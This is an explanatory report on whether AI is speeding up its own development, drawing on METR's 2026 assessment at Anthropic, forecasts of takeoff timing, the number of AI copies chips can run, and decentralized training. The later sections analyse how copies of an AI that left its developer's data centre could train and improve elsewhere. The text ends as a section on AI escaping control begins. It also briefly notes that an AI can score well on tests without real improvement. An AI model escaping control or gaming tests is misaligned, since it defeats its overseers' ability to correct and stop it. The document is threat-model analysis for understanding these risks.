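The transformer, the design behind today's language models, explained much of the rest. The LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The estimated gap at the scale of leading models in 2017 was about 77 times.

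Another advance was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. At the scale of 2023, these two changes together account for a gain of about 1,300 times, out of the 3,360 times that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. All the other changes multiply that gain by only 2.6. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller models, which had at most 29 million weights.

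The earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that such changes made a negligible difference. But it inferred this from the published results of many models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly at several sizes.

An AI that could run only small experiments would have noticed the transformer, because a 7.9-fold advantage is hard to miss. But it might well discard an idea that saves 5% in a small model and 90% in a large one. To find such ideas, it would have to use some of its limited computing power for large tests of methods that look unpromising.

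Computing power can also limit how much a new algorithm helps after it is discovered. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which improving an algorithm helps only until its quality matches the amount of computing available to train with it. If computing is 100 and quality is 50, doubling the quality doubles the AI's capabilities. Doubling it again achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement takes about 7.5 years at large scale and 17 years at small scale.

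Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get the most from the chips they have. A leading company would also start with an enormous number of chips, so it could keep using everything that already works at that scale and would lose only the extra gains from growing further.

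### Results that no computer can check

More chips won't help much if nobody can tell whether an experiment succeeded. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that AI does so well on some large software projects because automated tests show whether the program works, so the AI can catch a bad decision and try again. Without such a test, a bad decision can spoil all the work that follows.

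Much of AI research has no such test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' research proposals with what scientists went on to publish. The models often chose similar broad directions, but were much worse at finding the same specific approaches. This test is imperfect, because a proposal that nobody published could still be good.

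Some information also comes only from using AI in the world. A company can test a coding model overnight, but it may take months to learn whether an AI's business plan makes money or its medical advice keeps patients healthy. Simulations can replace some of this experience, but somebody has to check that they are accurate. Progress in business or medicine would then depend on how fast real results come in.

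Ron Bodkin built a model of this problem in *AI Takeoff* (2026), published in November. It separates two kinds of research judgement:

- **Transfer** is how well a gain in a small experiment carries over to a large model. A company can measure this by running the large model.
- **Validity** is how well a gain on the company's tests carries over to what it actually wants, such as a more useful or inventive AI. This is much harder to measure, partly because an AI can learn to do well on a test without getting better at the real task.

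Bodkin adapted the model from one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, research judgement improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If human researchers' judgement is normally distributed, this would take an average researcher to the level of the best of about 740. Bodkin kept this rate for transfer but reduced it to half a standard deviation for validity, which would take an average researcher only into the top third.

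The model predicts that AI will outperform top human experts in June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve at the fast rate, and in February 2029 if judgement of validity improves at the slower rate. Computing power nearly triples each year in both versions, so the 20-month delay comes entirely from slower progress in judging validity.

Bodkin assumed the lower rate, and there is little evidence about the true one. In four of their problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method from the models. Claude Opus 5.0 then used computing time about half as efficiently, which supports the idea that judgement is harder without a clear measure of success. But in this small test, judgement without a visible score had improved just as fast as judgement with one. Opus 5.0 was about nine times as efficient as the older Opus 4.5 with the scores hidden, compared with eight times when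 both models could see them.

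## What the 2026 measurements and forecasts imply

Bodkin's model, like most of the others, takes the effect of AI on research as an input. In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure that effect inside a leading AI company.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November.

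METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The evidence that METR could publish comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of how fast scores have risen since October 2025:

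| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year on the main estimate, and about 13 months' worth on the lowest, a speedup too small for anyone to have noticed. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

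METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

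Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing material includes the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

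Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

The published trend also depends on models that customers couldn't use. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared and no lasting change of pace. That interpretation no longer fits the data once METR adds Anthropic's newest internal models.

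Anthropic's estimate had been close to METR's. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra explains it, has a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. She thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimate can't show who is right, because its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values on both sides of 2.

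### Other reasons for a steeper line

METR's conclusion covers tasks with clear instructions and clear answers, and Lorica warns that it may not carry over to messier work. In an earlier study, METR found that maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. Even if models are improving at passing tests twice as fast as before, their judgement about which research to pursue may still be improving at the old rate.

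METR published a survey of public models two weeks after its assessment. In that survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

After METR's report came out, a blogger raised a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepting the steeper line but disputing its cause. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled, as even the public index shows. If AI agents had caused the second speedup on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has sped up once, by about the same amount. nostalgebraist therefore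 asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

This explanation fits the timing of Anthropic's speed-up without assuming that AI contributed to the research. It also agrees with Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with other models, which found both a one-off jump and faster progress, although several other curves fitted the data nearly as well. METR responds that AI now causes most of the acceleration, whatever started it. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't properly compare the two explanations.

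If Anthropic was catching up with an existing method, its scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line and eventually flatten as the method stops producing gains, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper.

The commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and thinks the self-improvement loop may have begun to gain strength. The data also fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a pace of 1.63 times the old one. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently, but dprkay adds that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. Hiring may also have contributed to the faster pace. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor.

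### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, then AI must be speeding up the company's researchers by far more than a factor of two, Cotra argues, because their work is only one of the things that make models better.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because better AI software gets more out of it. Training compute hasn't started growing faster, so the whole speed-up has to come from software. If total progress doubles from one unit a year to two, and software used to provide half of it, software progress has to triple from half a unit a year to one and a half. If software used to provide two-thirds, its progress has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

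Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. A company therefore needs four to nine times as much labour to make software improve two to three times as fast.

Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that, several months after the speed-up began, holding that pace requires a roughly tenfold increase in labour, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

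The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps, counts only the 80% of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI, and assumes that software used to supply half of all progress:

| Measured pace | Pace if only AI had changed | Software pace | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
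| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

All three measured paces lie within the range that METR said wouldn't surprise it. That range runs from a pace at which AI would be a very good tool to one at which it would already be doing most of the work.

Cotra explains that having ten times the labour is like having every researcher do everything ten times as fast. Giving each researcher nine assistants would achieve less, she says, because a team of ten gets much less than ten times as much done as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved a tenfold speedup by hiring any number of people.

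She also points out that Anthropic's staff informally give a similar figure, saying that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who use AI tend to take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Those tasks do go much faster, but the company gains less than the staff think.

METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on other grounds in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It said the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and previous research had shown how badly people estimate such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". When the company reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked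 for basic details, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

Another estimate is based on Anthropic's statement in July that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarises an argument by its researcher Thomas Kwa that, on standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. This estimate is a minimum, and it is several months older than the staff's figure of 12. Still, a range from slightly over two to 12 is too wide to establish how strong the loop is.

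### What a doubled pace shows about an explosion

Even a tenfold increase in labour wouldn't prove that an intelligence explosion is coming. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes two conclusions that people often conflate: that AI may fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and that progress may then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the first and moderately support the second.

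To judge the second, he follows the feedback loop through three stages.

**Better AI provides more research labour.** Anthropic's AI labour grew very quickly in a year when its models made about two years' worth of progress. Davidson would have expected that much progress to add much less labour, so he now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at 15% more research effort per point on Epoch AI's index. dprkay puts Anthropic's current pace at about 29 points a year on its own index. If the two scales are similar, and the whole of Cotra's tenfold gain came within that year, each point added only about 8% on average. But if nearly all of the gain came in the last 15 points, each of those added about 17%, which is above the threshold. This is a rough check, and the result depends on exactly when AI began to help,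 which METR's published evidence leaves vague.

**More labour produces more research.** This depends on whether a shortage of chips is holding researchers back. If labour and computing power are strong complements in Davidson's formula, no amount of extra labour can more than double the speed of software progress. That limit is too low if AI really is making software at Anthropic improve 2.4 times as fast. METR's lower figure of 1.3 for overall progress would mean software improves only 1.5 times as fast, which is within the limit.

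The first version of Davidson's *Updates from METR report*, from 12 November, said that the doubling "rules out" strong bottleneck views. Six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme one. He had always found it more plausible that chips would limit progress to several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that view.

It also can't show whether software progress needs ever-larger training runs, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the period. If software progress does need them, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, it could slow sharply in a software-only explosion. Davidson is somewhat reassured that METR didn't find serious bottlenecks over the next year, but not much, because METR isn't confident and Anthropic redacted the details. He considers this stage only slightly stronger than before.

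If factors other than AI caused part of the speed-up, some of the progress came because AI turned out to be easier to improve than expected. This makes Davidson slightly more optimistic about how much future research will achieve.

It also means that Anthropic's faster progress is still evidence even if AI contributed little to it. Someone who thinks, with nostalgebraist, that reasoning models explain the speedup should conclude that AIs aren't yet very productive researchers, but that a good idea can still double the pace. The second conclusion doesn't follow if Anthropic was also putting in much more of something else, such as staff or experiment compute.

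Overall, Davidson thinks the findings are definitely evidence for accelerating progress, but that "it could still go either way". He adds that full automation would make progress much faster even without any later acceleration. In the 12 November version, he put the speed-up at two to three times.

### How the forecasts moved

Of all the forecasters, the AI Futures Project reacted most strongly to METR's report, and it had already changed its forecasts several times. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), it described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent within 2027. The group thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but its median dates were later.

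By February 2026, AI progress seemed to be slower than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

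The update that followed METR's report was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which they say is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, this had less than a 4% chance. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up in 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

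The group now forecasts when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Lifland and colleagues all think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They used several methods to estimate the date:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
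- Extending the rise in how much research labour AI adds per index point gives July or December 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's main model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

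Most of the predicted dates depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3, several of the methods are wrong for the same reason. The February date is especially unreliable because it comes from the few runs that predicted an outcome to which the model had given a very low probability, and those runs probably have other unusual settings too. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

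They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone that falls short of superintelligence. If both milestones arrive in 2027, less than a year will separate them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field soon afterwards. He expects this by 2030 at the latest and considers 2027 plausible.

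Part of his evidence is how heavily the companies use their own models. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. These figures show rapid adoption, but they measure research inputs rather than results. dprkay also doubts that spending can keep doubling, since after three more doublings each of those OpenAI researchers would be using almost $60,000 worth of AI a day.

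Patel argues mainly from AI's progress in mathematics. AI went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 88 hours in 2026. It succeeded through persistence and by combining ideas from different areas, but showed little sign that it could ask deep new questions. Patel thinks AI research rewards these same strengths, because companies don't need an elegant theory of why a training method works in order to use it.

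The comparison is helpful where an AI can test its ideas easily, but much of AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker. Patel himself doesn't think current models can do everything people do at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says they lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

Ege Erdil, who had doubted that software progress could continue far without more chips, remained more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. The two agree that the difference between 20% and 50% isn't very large, given what is at stake.

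Erdil's 20% chance by 2029 and median of 2040 don't show how long he thinks the last stretch would take, after AI automates research. Both forecasts also include the years before automation. He could expect automation to come late and a fast takeoff to follow, or no fast takeoff at all.

Paul Christiano also became much more worried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause. This is compatible with his older case for a gradual takeoff, in which AI speeds up research well before it becomes superintelligent. METR thinks AI is speeding up research in this way at Anthropic.

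### Months, but not weeks

The forecasts can be compared only if their start and end points are next to each other:

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AI automates all coding | Superintelligence | Less than a year, in 2027 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026, at 65% of that pace | AI automates all coding, late 2027 | Superintelligence, mid-2029 | About a year and a half |
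| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks, 35–65% before 2028 | Less than a year if both happen in 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers, within about two years | AI matches the best experts in every field, by 2030 | About a year, or slightly more |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Not stated | AI beats any human expert, 20% before 2029 | Not stated |

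None of these dates implies a takeoff of weeks. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But that year begins in November 2026, so it includes the time needed to finish automating research. A simple model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues use as another check, gives about a year, assuming a software-only explosion happens at all.

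Software is also improving far too slowly today for a takeoff within weeks. Before the speed-up, software efficiency doubled every three months, so ten doublings would have taken 30 months. If software is now improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, they would take 10 to 12 months. Fitting them into one month would require software to improve 30 times as fast as it did before the speed-up. Under Cobb-Douglas, with no extra experiment compute, that would require 900 times the original research labour, and Cotra estimates that today's multiple is about ten. If labour and chips are even mild complements, it would require more than two billion times the original labour, unless better software also greatly reduces the compute that experiments need.

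However, a takeoff that lasts most of a year can still be very fast in its final weeks. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, for example, the tenth doubling takes eight days. People outside the company who learned of the new AI near the end would have only a few weeks to react, even if its developer had seen the acceleration coming for months.

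## What more copies add to the speed

A one-month takeoff would need hundreds of times as much research labour as AI companies had before AI began to help. Copying an AI researcher could supply that labour, since each extra copy needs only chips to run on. The speedup depends on how many copies the available chips can run and how much each extra copy contributes.

### How many copies the chips can run

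The number of copies is the number of chips multiplied by how many copies each chip can run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates this for the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 to 2027. It starts from the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory whose scarcity limits AI chip production.

They found that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Working day and night, the agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. These figures measure only the hours worked, not the quality of the work.

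They are also much higher than they would be if every copy needed its own few dozen chips. Loading a leading model takes about that many, but the same chips can then run many sessions at once, each working on a separate task and each counting as a copy. This saves a lot of time because the chips have to read the weights from memory each time the model writes a token (a word or part of a word), and one read can serve all the sessions. A rack of 72 chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read the weights of Kimi K2.6, a leading openly available model, whether it is writing for one user or for hundreds. The developer in the earlier example, with 20,000 chips and 40 for each loaded model, could therefore run far more than 500 agents.

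Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all 3.4 million of them had run Kimi K2.6. Dividing by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI allowed for each user, gives the number of copies:

| Text each copy has to keep in view | Output of all the chips, per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 570 million |
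| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 14 million |

AI researchers would often be close to the bottom row, because an agent that works for hours on a large program has to keep a lot of code and earlier results in context. Running each copy faster also reduces how many can run at once. At 350 tokens a second, the same chips could run at most a tenth as many.

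A single company has only a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user, had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a common Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025. About half of its computing power, or about 5.5% of the world's AI computing power, went to research and training. That half could run roughly two million copies of Kimi K2.6 in the bottom row, but only if OpenAI stopped all its training and experiments.

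In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index behind this estimate, from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), counts chips' memory and the links between them as well as their calculating speed. If a company's capacity grew at the same rate, it could run three times as many copies after nine months, even without better software.

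### More copies, faster copies and more able copies

Better software can let developers run more copies of an AI, make each copy think faster, or make each copy more capable. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* illustrates this with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold gain might look like. After such a gain, developers could train models as good as those that would have needed a million times as much computing power with the old software.

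| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 30,000 | 30 million |
| Speed of thought | 30 times human | 120 times human |
| Ability | Level with top human experts | Far above top human experts |

The gap in ability between the later copies and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. At the recent pace of AI progress, the whole change would take six years.

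A large company could probably already run a workforce the size of the first one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, so a copy at 30 times human speed would write 300 words, or about 400 tokens, a second. If 30,000 such copies needed no more computing power per token than Kimi K2.6, they would use about a sixth of what OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025. The true share could be much higher, because an expert-level AI may need more computing power per token and faster copies use chips less efficiently. The same forecast predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power.

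In Greenblatt's example, the workforce (the number of copies multiplied by their speed) grows from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion. This 4,000-fold increase in labour wouldn't make research 4,000 times as fast.

### The penalty for working in parallel

The penalty for parallel work, λ in Jones's equation, is an exponent on the number of copies. If λ is 0.5, for example, 1,000 times as many copies do about 32 times as much research (1,000^0.5), and doubling the research takes four times as many copies.

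| Exponent | 10 times the copies | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 10 times the research | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 63 times | 4,000 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 8 times | 63 times |

Davidson and Houlden use an exponent of 0.6 to account for duplicated work. They multiply it by 0.5, because they attribute half of software progress to labour and half to experiments, which gives 0.3. They consider anything from 0.15 to 0.6 possible, so a thousandfold increase in copies could make software progress 3 to 63 times as fast.

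Nobody has measured the penalty for adding copies of an AI. It could be larger than for people, because copies of the same model start with the same knowledge and may keep trying the same ideas. It could also be smaller, because copies might coordinate better. Davidson and Houlden suggest that copies might share their internal calculations directly instead of using words, and guess that better coordination could be worth a factor of 3 to 10.

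Faster copies avoid most of this problem. Suppose finding a fault in a program takes 30 hours of thought, and each step depends on the one before. Thirty copies working at human speed can't divide the job between them, but one copy that thinks 30 times as fast finishes in an hour. Davidson and Houlden calculate that software progress would be 2.8 times as fast with 30 times as many copies, and 5.5 times as fast if the original number of copies thought 30 times as fast. The second figure is still far below 30 because the computing power for experiments stays the same.

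In Greenblatt's example, 1,000 times as many copies would make software progress eight times as fast, and a fourfold increase in thinking speed would double that to 16 times. These figures leave out the gain in ability, which may matter most and is the hardest to measure. Davidson and Houlden convert that gain into an equivalent number of extra copies, but Tadepalli's objection to treating many weak researchers as interchangeable with a strong one applies to this conversion.

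Extra copies of the AI are a reason to expect a faster takeoff than the software models predict only if they run on additional chips. The returns to research (r) already include the work of the extra copies that a company can run on the same chips as its software becomes more efficient.

A company can get those chips by buying them or by taking them away from customers. If OpenAI moved the half of its chips that serves customers to research, and kept the same split between AI labour and experiments, its software progress would become about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The range comes from two versions of Davidson and Houlden's formula. The lower figure includes a penalty for duplicated work in both labour and experiments run in parallel, while the higher figure applies the penalty only to labour.

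### Training over slow connections

The rest of the world's computers are another possible source of chips. Whether copies could get onto them is a separate question from whether they could improve once there.

To train a large model, an AI needs many chips with a lot of memory and fast links between them. Together, the chips have to store the weights and several other numbers for each weight. In the simplest arrangement, each chip works on a different piece of data, and the chips then combine their changes to the weights so that they all start the next step from the same model. Fast links in a data centre let them do this after every step.

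Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging the changes would take about eight days per step. Training takes about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would last around 5,000 years.

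Researchers have found several ways to send less data. DiLoCo, a 2023 method, lets each group of chips train alone for up to 500 steps before it combines its changes with the others. This cuts communication 500-fold with a small loss in quality. Other methods send only the largest changes, round them to a few bits each, and save the rest to send later.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used these techniques to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. When they published it in March, they called it the largest training run of its kind. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Every group trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes, so its chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Groups could join or leave at any time, and an automatic check determined which contributions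 were used.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%, but did slightly better on several other tests. This is strong evidence that slow links don't prevent training at this scale, although the comparison is with a model from 2023. The participants also used expensive chips connected over ordinary internet links, which is much easier than training on ordinary home computers.

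Smaller machines can take part in training if each one holds only a piece of the model. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which machines spread over the internet trained different layers of Pluralis-8B, a model with eight billion weights. This reduces the memory each machine needs, but the machines have to exchange heavily compressed intermediate results throughout training.

Frontier training runs are still far larger. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 calculations, by the standard estimate of six calculations per weight for each token. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, or 1,000 times as many. At the speeds Lidin and colleagues reported, the Covenant-72B run would have taken about 80 days, close to the roughly 90 days of recent frontier runs, so the difference is almost entirely in how much computing each run could do per day.

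The gap between training runs over the internet and frontier runs has been shrinking. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubted that they would, because someone would have to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins on its members' computers. At its peak, it had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days, but models of that scale are no longer close to the frontier.

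A developer can spread training over its own data centres much more easily than volunteers can train a model together over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes the two, although both rely on methods that reduce communication. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart for one enormous training run. The developer can pay for dedicated fibre-optic cables between the sites, so distance matters much less than it does for volunteers.

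### What scattered copies could improve

Harness changes need no training, so a copy that finds a good one can quickly share it with the others. Sending ten megabytes of new files to another copy over a home connection takes less than two seconds. A new set of weights for Kimi K2.6 is about 500 gigabytes, which would take more than two hours to download at 500 megabits a second, or 18 hours at 60.

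Many copies could also test different harnesses at the same time. If the test is an hour-long task, 1,000 copies can try 1,000 versions in an hour and all switch to the best one, so they may need fewer rounds of testing to reach a given level. But harness gains soon level off when the underlying model stays the same, so scattered copies could improve very quickly for a while and then stop making much progress.

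Copies of the AI could contribute more through reinforcement learning, because most of the computing goes into attempting tasks, and machines can make these attempts separately, even with weights a few updates out of date. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights, according to Epoch AI. The machines making the attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. But each copy still needs enough hardware to run the model, and some machines have to do the training and send out the new weights.

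Scattering copies over ordinary networks would slow self-improvement if the number of chips stayed the same. Training on eight separate groups of chips instead of one has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

An AI that left a data centre would probably have far fewer chips as well. At the end of 2025, the largest active network for training over the internet had about 1/300 of the computing power of a frontier data centre. By Davidson and Houlden's formulas, an AI that had only this network would improve its software 30 to 100 times more slowly, without counting losses from slow connections. A doubling of efficiency that took eight days in the data centre would take between eight months and just over two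 years on the network.

An AI that kept its data centre and also used outside machines wouldn't have this problem, but it would gain little from ordinary computers. Folding@home at its peak would have added less than 1% to the computing power of a frontier data centre. To double the pace of software progress, the outside machines would have to provide roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times as much useful computing power as the data centre.

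That much computing power does exist, mostly in other data centres. The largest single site had less than 2% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. An AI that could use ten such sites instead of one might improve its software four to six times as fast, if fast cables connected the sites. Moving onto millions of ordinary computers would mostly make the AI more widespread, without speeding up its improvement much.

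## How an AI could come to run outside its developer's control

An AI could still be much harder to stop if it were more widespread, especially if its copies were uncontrolled. Uncontrolled copies could become widespread in several ways.

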